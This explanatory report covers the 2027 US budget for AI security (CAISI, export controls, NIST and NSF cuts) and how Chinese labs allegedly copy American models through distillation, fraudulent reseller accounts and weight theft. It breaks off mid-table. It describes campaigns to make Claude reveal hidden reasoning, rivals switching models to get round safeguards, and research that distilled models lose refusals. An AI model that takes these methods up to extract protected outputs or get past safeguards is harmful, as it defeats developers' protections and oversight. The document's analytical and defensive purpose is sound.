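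The US government's fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026. Months before a fiscal year starts, the president sends Congress a budget request, which has no legal force. An authorisation is a law that sets up a programme or gives it duties, and it often names a sum that Congress may provide later. An appropriation is the law that provides the money, and agencies cannot spend it until the House and Senate have passed the same text and the president has signed it.

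Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for 2026. Officials and lawmakers have proposed larger amounts, which Congress has not provided. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, lists a request to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027. A bill that the House Science Committee approved in June would authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposes $100 million a year.

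Agencies may not spend appropriated money as Congress intended. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, by the research advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, describes growing concern in Congress that agencies delay, redirect or fail to spend money. The group wrote on 19 November that talks on the 2027 budget were still under way. Until Congress agrees on a budget, agencies depend on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December.

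### What lawmakers and the White House have proposed

The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) compares the 2026 appropriations with the president's requests for 2027. The best short guide to the Senate's plans is the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which summarizes a bill that is still a committee draft. The table combines these figures with the main bills on AI security, as of early December 2026.

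| Measure | Amount | Status | Reason given | What the money protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's budget | Up to $10M for 2026; $28M for 2027 | 2026 enacted; 2027 requested | For 2027: "dominance over foreign competitors" and analysis of Chinese models | AI systems; people, from misuse of AI |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (CAISI) | $20M a year, 2027–2032 | House Science Committee approved it in June | American leadership and national security | AI systems; some work on control of AI |
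| Great American AI Act, section 102 (CAISI) | $100M a year, 2027–2029 | Discussion draft, June | National security; threats from a "foreign competitor" | All three kinds of AI security |
| Same draft, section 311 (grants for open-source software) | No sum | Discussion draft, June | Better cybersecurity; no mention of China or adversaries | People and networks |
| Same draft, section 321 (report on model weights) | No sum | Discussion draft, June | Risk of theft and breaches; no mention of China or adversaries | AI systems |
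| Bureau of Industry and Security | $414.2M for 2027 | Senate committee draft, November | "Foreign adversaries" | None of the three directly |
| Defence authorisation, section 234 (data security pilot) | None in the section's title | House text, December | None in the section's title | AI systems |
| Defence appropriations, including DARPA research | $1.07 trillion for the whole bill | Senate committee recommendation | "Increasingly aligned adversaries", with China first | Mostly other military needs |
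| National Science Foundation | $8.8B for 2027 | Senate committee draft, November | Keeping America at the forefront of AI and other fields | Mostly other research |

These figures exclude classified work. The National Security Agency, for example, runs an AI Security Center but does not publish its budget.

### More work for CAISI

The AI Security and Innovation Act would put CAISI into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0. Obernolte, its sponsor, called the bill's $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Roll Call reported that he then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher figure but did not want the question to delay the bill. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment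 to lift a cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire.

By voice vote, the committee expanded the centre's work to include standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and tracking AI systems that do AI research on their own. The last task has more to do with control of AI than with theft or Chinese hackers. The authorised sum stayed at $20 million, $8 million less than the president requested for 2027 and less than half of the $50 million that Yusuf Mahmood had suggested to Congress as a minimum.

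The case for increasing CAISI's budget is partly about China. Gates and Szakal write that the centre would test American systems for cyber, chemical and biological dangers and analyse "frontier PRC models" (PRC stands for People's Republic of China). But the first purpose they list for the increase is to speed up American innovation and get other countries to adopt American AI, so even this small sum goes partly towards faster development.

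Obernolte and Trahan give CAISI's director 27 duties in their draft. Several concern AI security in the narrow sense, such as guidance against tampering with models, extracting them or poisoning their training data. Others have little to do with security, such as a list of occupations that should get priority for training. The duties refer to systems made by a "foreign competitor", which the sponsors do not define. They define "foreign adversary" by citing a list in existing law of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but they never use that term in the duties.

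Taxpayers would not have to pay the whole cost, because CAISI could charge fees to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and to the auditors who inspect them. That partly answers the objection that rich companies should pay for their own security. But the section on CAISI, including the fees, would expire after three years.

### Export controls get the big increase

Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, $235 million for 2026, and the president requested $450 million for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate committee's draft would give it $414.2 million, 76 percent more than in 2026. The administration requested an increase of $215 million for BIS, nearly 13 times the $17 million increase it requested for CAISI, which tests AI systems.

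The Senate Appropriations Committee's one-line reason is that BIS protects "valuable, advanced technologies from foreign adversaries". BIS handles many technologies besides AI chips, so only part of the money concerns AI. Export enforcement does not make an American model harder to steal or tamper with, but it can limit the damage from a theft, because a thief needs many good chips to run a frontier model for large numbers of users.

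In the same summary, senators name China when they explain NASA's budget, which includes $8.3 billion for the Artemis programme and is meant to win "the race against China to the Moon". When they explain funding for AI research, they write only of keeping America at the forefront. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) draft of the bill requires at least $16.4 million to be spent on enforcing duties on unfairly cheap Chinese imports, which is more than CAISI received for all its work in 2026.

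### Defence and research

The annual defence authorisation sets policy and authorises spending for the military. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the versions that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a text from early December, comes with a joint explanatory statement, which usually means that negotiators from both chambers have reached a deal.

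Section 234 of that text is the most plainly about AI security. It would create a pilot programme for "automated data security posture management" in AI systems. Such software searches an organisation's computers for sensitive data and checks who can reach it, which could help guard training data or model weights. Section 219 covers "cyber hardening" of weapons, meaning protecting military equipment from hackers, whether or not the equipment or the hackers use AI. Even if the bill becomes law, the Pentagon will need appropriations to pay for either measure.

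The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends nearly $1.073 trillion and lists China first among adversaries. Most of that money is for people, ships, munitions and other ordinary military needs, so the total should not be counted as spending on AI security. The relevant part includes projects at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In August 2025, for example, DARPA awarded $8.5 million to the three winning teams in a contest to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws. Such tools help defend hospitals and power companies from attack but do not prevent the theft of AI models.

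The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the research at American universities, presents the same difficulty on a smaller scale. AI is one of many fields it supports, and AI security is a small part of AI. Congress did separately fund the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and students access to computing power and data. MacKenzie reports in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* that the 2026 law provided $30 million for it. Obernolte says researchers need the resource to develop "safe and trustworthy AI", but they may use it for any kind of AI research.

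### Model weights get a study

Theft of model weights is central to the argument about China, but Section 321 of the draft Great American AI Act, which addresses it, would not fund any protection. It would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report within a year on how developers protect the weights of highly capable models and whether they do it well enough. The section's title also mentions data centres, but its list of topics does not.

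A study is a reasonable first step if Congress does not know how good the companies' defences are. It would also supply evidence for the disputed premise that firms underinvest in security. But an auditor's report would not itself prevent theft, and Congress would need to pass another law to act on its findings.

The cybersecurity title's section 311 would also let the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) give grants to maintainers of important open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Large AI developers would have to let those maintainers use models that are good at finding flaws. Section 301 would extend until 2035 a 2015 law that helps companies and the government share information about attacks. These measures would protect ordinary networks, and companies would bear part of the cost.

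The draft's strongest protection for weights is section 111, which would require each large developer to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how it secures its weights against unauthorised copying or alteration. A developer that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per day of violation. If the requirement worked, it could protect models more than a larger CAISI budget would, at little cost to the public.

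### Set beside company spending

Federal sums are very small compared with industry spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest $650 billion in 2026, or about $1.2 million a minute. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of CAISI's requested 2027 budget in 23 minutes and the Senate's figure for BIS in less than six hours.

The comparison shows how little money the government has to test what the companies build. It does not show that protection is underfunded, because most of the $650 billion is for data centres and chips. The companies' own security budgets would be a fairer comparison, but developers rarely publish them.

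### Cuts to the same agencies

The president has asked for deep cuts at two agencies that do much of the government's civilian work on AI. NIST's budget would fall from $1,847 million in 2026 to $854 million in 2027, but $663 million of the 2026 total was for local projects chosen by members of Congress. Gates and Szakal put the 2026 total without those projects at $1,184 million, so the cut would be 28 percent. More than half of that cut would come from ending a programme that helps small manufacturers.

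The cut to NIST's laboratories is more relevant. The president's request would reduce their budget from $844 million to $729 million. CAISI, which is part of the same account, would gain $17 million, so the other laboratory programmes would lose about $132 million. The House committee's bill would give the laboratories $725 million.

NSF's budget would fall 55 percent, from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion. COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026), from an association of social scientists, gives the House committee's figure as $7 billion. The Senate committee's figure of $8.8 billion would keep the agency's budget about the same.

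Congress often rejects cuts that the president requests. The $325 million cut to NIST that Haley Stevens protested in January was a request for fiscal 2026. The technology news site MeriTalk reported that a House panel rejected it and proposed an increase. The final bill passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, and it set aside at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI. NIST's laboratories lost about $13 million that year, much less than the president had requested.

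The White House made a similar request for CISA in May 2025, asking Congress to cut the agency's budget by $491 million, about a sixth. The proposal is directly relevant to fears of Chinese hacking because CISA helps defend federal networks and critical infrastructure. The agency's 2027 budget is in the Homeland Security bill that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published on 12 November.

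### Do the cuts contradict the talk about China?

Critics see hypocrisy in these numbers. The House Appropriations Committee's Republican majority promises in its bill summary, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, to invest "in efforts to counter Communist China" while total spending falls by $670 million. The committee's Democrats reply in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* that the bill would gut trade programmes that fight other countries' unfair practices. The Stand Up for Science Foundation criticises the White House, contrasting the president's promise of a "Golden Age of Science" with a budget request that would shrink nearly every major civilian research account.

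The administration says it is cutting other work. NIST officials told their advisers in June that the 2027 request would "protect investments" in AI, quantum science, cybersecurity and a few other fields. The NSF request would also concentrate a smaller budget on AI and quantum research. The administration justified the earlier cut at NIST by complaining of grants for teaching materials that it said promoted a "radical climate agenda". It accused CISA of working on censorship instead of defending networks.

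That answer is fair for CAISI and BIS, since the president asked for large increases at both. It is weaker for related work at NIST and NSF-funded universities. CAISI is supposed to develop its security guidance with NIST's other laboratories, and many future AI security researchers will train at universities on NSF grants. Cutting NSF by more than half, even while protecting the AI programmes, could leave CAISI with fewer people to hire despite its bigger budget.

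The charge of hypocrisy also fits the White House better than Congress as a whole. The Senate committee would keep NSF's budget flat and give BIS most of the increase the president requested. The House committee is more open to the charge, because it promised to counter China in a bill that would give NIST's laboratories even less than the president requested.

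## How can a rival copy or steal an American AI model?

A rival can copy an American model in two main ways. The first is distillation, which means sending the model huge numbers of requests through the service its owner sells and training another model on the answers. This produces a partial copy, and American agencies and companies accuse Chinese developers of doing it on an enormous scale. The second is stealing the model's weights, by breaking into the owner's computers or recruiting someone who works there. This would produce an exact copy, but no government or developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a closed frontier model.

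### How a student model learns from its teacher

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model in training the student. The original method, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, requires access to the teacher's probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it gives every possible token a probability. Given the text "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" 90 percent, "Sydney" 6 percent and other words the rest. Training adjusts the student's weights until its probabilities match all of those numbers, so the student learns from the probabilities of wrong answers as well as from the right answer.

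Customers of a closed model usually see only the text. As Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, a rival therefore has to use a simpler method, which developers call supervised fine-tuning. It collects prompts (x) and the teacher's answers (y), then trains the student to make those answers as likely as possible. Training lowers this quantity, called the loss:

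loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the student assigns to each token of the teacher's answer, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. If the student assigned "Canberra" a probability of 90 percent, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. At 1 percent, it adds about 4.6, and training changes the weights much more. After enough examples, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written, even for new prompts.

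American developers also use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Distillation is not illegal, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to train competing ones. Distillation becomes illicit when done covertly, on a large scale and against those terms. Using stolen payment cards or false identities to do it is a separate offence.

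### What the student gets

DeepSeek published a test of distillation in which it trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on answers from its own model, R1. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8 percent. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 62.1 percent against R1's 71.5 percent. A model with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9 percent on AIME and 33.8 percent on GPQA. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which compares these results, also notes that OpenAI's distilled "mini" models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. Distillation therefore transfers a way of solving problems more easily than it transfers everything the original model knows.

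A model trained on another model's answers mostly does not inherit its safeguards. Some safeguards, such as the programs that screen requests and the staff who close accounts, are part of the developer's service rather than the model. The original model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is in its weights, but the new model can learn it only from examples of refusals, and a rival has a strong incentive to collect answers instead.

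Experiments support this explanation, with some complications. In *DART* (2026), a student learned its teacher's reasoning but not the unstated limits that kept the teacher's answers safe. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks can even weaken refusals the student had already learned. Its experiments used training that changes relatively few of the model's numbers, so the effect may differ in size in full training.

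Distillation can make some behaviours worse and others better. In tests from *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), a distilled model gave stereotyped answers to 10.5 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 4.9 percent for an ordinary model. But in one privacy test, the distilled model leaked information 5 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the ordinary model. Developers may miss such changes because, according to *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026), evaluations of distilled models usually check whether they can do the original model's tasks.

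In its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic says its own research found that a student model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities from exchanges that contain little about either subject. This is plausible, since better general reasoning helps with almost everything. But Anthropic gives no figures for the effect, and it competes with the firms it accuses.

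### Resellers and hidden reasoning

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Chinese laboratories usually reach it through resellers known as "transfer stations". These resellers open thousands of accounts under false identities and pay with fake or stolen cards, or they use stolen access keys. They pass each customer's request to Claude and send back the answer.

Some resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them as training data. Anthropic found that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought such transcripts. It also accused MiniMax of using a shell company to run a reseller that offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. These conversations are valuable partly because they contain questions from real users. AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*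 that good prompts are now often harder to get than good answers.

Laboratories particularly want the teacher's reasoning, which is the written work a frontier model produces on a hard problem before it gives a final answer. A student model can learn to imitate each step of that work token by token, whereas it would learn little about solving equations from "x = 7" alone. American developers therefore hide the reasoning or show customers a summary. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have repeatedly tried to get Claude to output its full reasoning, and that most attempts failed but some worked. One laboratory tried more than twelve thousand different requests, then used the successful ones as the basis for a larger campaign.

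### How large the campaigns were

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The numbers in the September report are much larger. The daily averages below are Anthropic's totals divided by the number of days in each period, counting May to July as 92 days.

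| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

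DeepSeek's total was much smaller than Alibaba's, but it covers only two weeks, during which DeepSeek sent requests at more than half of Alibaba's average pace. Anthropic does not say how many requests DeepSeek sent during the rest of the summer.

Counts of exchanges don't measure how many training examples a company collected. Zhipu made about three million exchanges over ten days in June, mostly to have Claude clean up material it had already harvested. Alibaba also had Claude help with its AI research. The counts can also change a great deal. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reported an earlier figure for Alibaba that was less than a fifth of the September one.

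Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the companies with high confidence, but outsiders cannot check its account records. Identifying a suspicious account is not enough to show which company was behind a request, because some accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Other evidence supports the general accusation, though not the exact counts. Just Security reports that OpenAI, in its February complaint to Congress, said DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, and found researchers openly describing how they trained Chinese models on answers from American ones. In a 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that it had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and made 10,750 training examples for a Qwen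 model, far fewer than the 151 million exchanges.

### What 151 million exchanges might cost

Neither Anthropic nor Alibaba has said how many tokens the Alibaba campaign involved, so any estimate requires assumptions. Interconnects suggested 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for the campaigns that Anthropic described in February. The table also includes a low case of 1,000 tokens per exchange and uses a round price of $10 per million tokens for illustration.

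| Assumed tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Cost at an assumed $10 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 151 billion | $1.5 million |
| 10,000 | 1.5 trillion | $15 million |
| 25,000 | 3.8 trillion | $38 million |

Even the highest figure is less than 0.1% of the $53 billion that Alibaba planned to invest in AI over three years. The actual cost may have been much lower, because a subscription can be cheaper than paying per token and someone using a stolen card doesn't pay at all.

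The token totals also look too large to be training data alone. Epoch AI cites a case in which about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and Lambert's team used 20 billion to fine-tune its own model, Olmo 3. The middle estimate is 75 times as large as the Olmo set. Alibaba may have discarded most of the text, or the average exchange may have been short. The totals may also count the same text many times, because an agent working on a long task usually sends the earlier steps back to the model with every request.

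### Customers who thought they were using Kimi

Anthropic found that Chinese companies were sending their own customers' requests to Claude. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and showed Claude's answers to people who thought they were using Kimi. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did something similar with selected customers who used its models through coding tools. Xiaomi answered customers with its own model but later replayed their saved conversations to Claude.

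The relays sent confidential material from China and Russia to an American company. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks probably has links to the Chinese military, uploaded footage of one person from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, including some outside military facilities, and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. A DeepSeek customer exposed working passwords for a database belonging to a Russian agency associated with the defence ministry. The relays also forwarded requests from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese city's police.

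Ordinary users lost privacy as well. The conversations that Xiaomi replayed contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people, in at least a dozen languages. Many of these people had reached Xiaomi's model through services popular in the United States and Europe, although Anthropic found no sign that Americans' data was exposed. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers about the relay, and thinks DeepSeek's customers probably didn't know.

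If Anthropic is right, the relays also make it harder to compare American and Chinese models. A tester who used Kimi through Moonshot's own service could, in principle, have been testing Claude instead. Downloading Kimi's weights and running them independently would avoid this problem.

### Problems with the September advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published the American government's most detailed accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

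The agencies accuse Beijing of being aware of the campaigns. They do not say that it ordered or paid for them, which would be a much stronger charge, so their statement does not show that the distillation was state-sponsored. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general, as a way to make AI cheaper for factories, but contain no instructions for companies to distil American models.

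Some of the agencies' details cannot be right as written. They list twelve American models that DeepSeek distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, and most of the supposed teachers did not exist yet:

| Model on the agencies' list | Public release | Available before R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
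| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 if this means GPT-4o mini; April 2025 if GPT-4.1 mini | Unclear |
| "GPT-4 Nano" | April 2025, if this means GPT-4.1 nano | No |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

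The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released V3.1 and V3.2 later that year, and it could have trained these on the outputs of newer models. That still doesn't explain how DeepSeek could have distilled GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the middle of 2025. DeepSeek may well have distilled every model on the list at some point, but the list is poor evidence that distillation produced the version of R1 that led stocks to fall in January 2025.

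DeepSeek has denied part of the charge. When it published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 in September 2025, its researchers told the referees that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from the web, which contains plenty of AI-written text. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication", according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, was not completely sure but thought other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work showed that DeepSeek hadn't needed OpenAI's examples. The denial does not cover Claude or anything DeepSeek did later.

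The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure is incomplete, but access fees are probably not the main reason. At $10 per million tokens, the 4 billion tokens in Epoch AI's example would cost $40,000. DeepSeek itself said the $5.6 million left out earlier research and experiments, which usually cost far more.

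The agencies' claim that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 in Kimi K3 is possible but doubtful. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 37 days later, on 16 July. That might have left time for some late fine-tuning, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. In its September report, Anthropic says Moonshot's campaign mostly targeted Claude Opus, and it mentions an attempt on Fable only in its account of Zhipu.

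### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' work. A US official told Reuters that Washington believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The agencies base their conclusion on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much Chinese companies wanted the data but don't measure how much their models improved.

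In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. From a handful of cases, an Epoch AI author guessed that distillation could let a company approach broad frontier ability with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. The author admits that the evidence is thin. In one case, Olmo 3 beat similar open models with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of the reason.

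Distillation also cannot replace reinforcement learning, the stage of training that now produces many of the largest gains. In this stage, a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The attempts have to come mainly from the model being trained, so Claude's answers are of limited use. Lambert says distilled examples help most at the start, when a company wants its model to learn an unfamiliar skill such as research-level physics. After that the company still has to build practice problems, filter data and run a great deal of reinforcement learning itself.

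*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) goes further and argues that Chinese laboratories distil mainly because it is cheaper than hiring experts to write examples, as American companies do. China has plenty of experts, so the author expects that losing access to American models would not slow its laboratories much. DeepSeek showed that worked examples are not essential by training one version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone, but this was less efficient, which matters to companies short of chips. The author works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other companies' models, and so has both experience and a stake in the matter.

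Two people familiar with Chinese AI companies' operations told Reuters that distillation was one of several factors in the companies' progress, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, credited K3's success largely to talent, infrastructure and resources, DW reported. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also treats distillation as only a partial explanation, because American AI leaders have recognised genuine innovations in Chinese technical reports.

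Distillation probably saves Chinese developers a good deal of time and computing power, especially when they enter a new field, but the public evidence does not show that it is the main reason for China's progress. Z.ai's reported delay, which an unnamed source blamed partly on better American defences, is an early sign that losing access to American models slows Chinese developers down. If Chinese models fall further behind as those defences improve, the agencies' view will become much more convincing.

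Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused China in April of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts, but he also called distilled models "fragile foundations" and said their makers should have little confidence in them, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, distillation threatens the American lead less than the agencies suggest.

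### What Beijing says

Chinese officials mostly defend distillation as normal. When Americans raised the subject at a meeting in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side called it a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments, a US official told Reuters. In public, Beijing has called the accusations baseless and American threats of sanctions "technological bullying". The Chinese embassy in Washington also denied the accusations and said Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reported.

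A memo from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai argues that Washington wants to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, aligned with American interests. American companies also borrow from China, and *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. This comparison only partly supports Beijing's case, because Chinese developers published those models' weights for others to use, while Anthropic forbids what it says Alibaba did and tries to stop it.

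### Can developers stop it?

American developers can make distillation slower and more expensive. The three agencies recommend that developers watch for suspicious patterns, share information with one another and subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers. Changing answers is risky because a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic also asks some suspicious users to prove their identity.

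Safeguards on one model can also push a rival towards another. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up when the model's protections spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Limiting who can use a model seems to work better. Anthropic offers Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 only to selected customers, and has seen no attempts to distil them. Few companies could afford to restrict all their models this way, and Interconnects doubts that anyone can fully prevent distillation while frontier models are on general sale.

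### Stealing the weights

None of these measures would stop a thief who copied the weights, because the thief would never need to send the owner another request.

Frontier models are large, but a thief could still copy one over a network. American developers seldom publish the size of their best models, but MiniMax's M4 has 2.74 trillion weights. If each weight takes up one byte, the model is 2.74 terabytes, which would take about six hours to transfer at one gigabit per second and more than eight months at one megabit per second. Limiting outgoing traffic is therefore a promising defence, especially since the text that a model sends to customers takes up very little space.

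*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard reference on the subject, identifies 38 distinct attack methods and sorts them into nine categories. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote it for RAND, an American research organisation. Two of the categories are running unauthorised code and using stolen credentials, according to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The others include physical break-ins, tampering with suppliers, and bribing or coercing employees. A developer has to guard against all of them, because one successful attack is enough to steal a model.

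Nevo and colleagues also defined five security levels, known as SL1 to SL5. Each describes the strongest kind of attacker that a developer can probably keep out:

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
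| SL4 | Routine operation by a leading state's hackers | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attackers that SL5 is meant to stop have a hundred times the budget of those at SL4. *Threat Model*, a later document on designing systems for SL5, assumes that these attackers have knowledge years ahead of public research and access that their governments have built up over decades. Its main example of a company that needs such protection is one close to fully automating AI research. A model stolen at that point might help a rival build the next one.

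### How secure are American laboratories?

*Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, notes that AI companies do not publicly state where they stand on RAND's scale. Anthropic came fairly close in May 2025, when it said it had put more than 100 security controls in place, including limits on outgoing traffic, to protect the weights of its newest model from most criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It explicitly excluded the most sophisticated state attackers and some insiders. That sounds closer to SL3 than to SL4 or SL5, although Anthropic did not use those labels and may have improved its security since. Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to RAND's levels when recommending security for models with dangerous abilities, but it does not report which level the company has reached.

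Higher levels of security may require new technology as well as more money. SecurityWeek reported that RAND's researchers doubted whether current methods could secure future models that must interact with the internet. The most secure design would keep the weights in a few isolated places and give very few people access to them, but researchers need to experiment on models and customers need to use them. This design would therefore slow research and make the product less convenient.

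The dollar cost of better security is uncertain, and RAND's figures cover only the cost of an attack. For illustration, if better security added one percent to the $650 billion that the four technology giants plan to invest in 2026, it would cost $6.5 billion, more than 200 times CAISI's requested budget for 2027.

### What thieves have taken so far

In the best-documented case of AI theft for China's benefit, Linwei Ding, the engineer convicted in January 2026, copied Google's plans for AI chips and for the software that runs its data centres. The theft did not involve model weights. Ding uploaded files to a personal account over about a year, and Google did not find out until late 2023. Prosecutors tied him to two Chinese technology companies. His case shows that an employee with ordinary access could take valuable secrets even from a large, experienced company with far more security staff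 than a young AI laboratory.

This kind of know-how may be even harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the earlier framework to the techniques that make AI systems better, and lists 44 ways to steal them. A spy has to get terabytes of data out of a building to steal weights, but an employee can give away an important training method in a short conversation. RAND suggests that most frontier developers may already be taking many of the precautions that the framework's lower security levels require.

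Model weights have also leaked through people who had permission to use them. In 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In 2024, an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. No one has shown that a state was behind either leak.

The lack of a confirmed state theft of model weights is only weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and a company that did notice might not disclose it. For now, the case for protecting weights depends on how much a theft would matter and how capable the attackers are, while millions of recorded exchanges support the case against distillation.

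## Are Chinese open-weight models a security risk to those who run them?

Chinese open-weight models carry real security risks for the people who run them, but sending data to China is mostly not one of them. A company that uses a Chinese developer's own app or API sends every request to that developer's servers. The same company could instead download the weights, or rent a copy from an American cloud provider, and run the model on machines the developer cannot reach. The risks depend on this choice:

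| Risk | Developer's own service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
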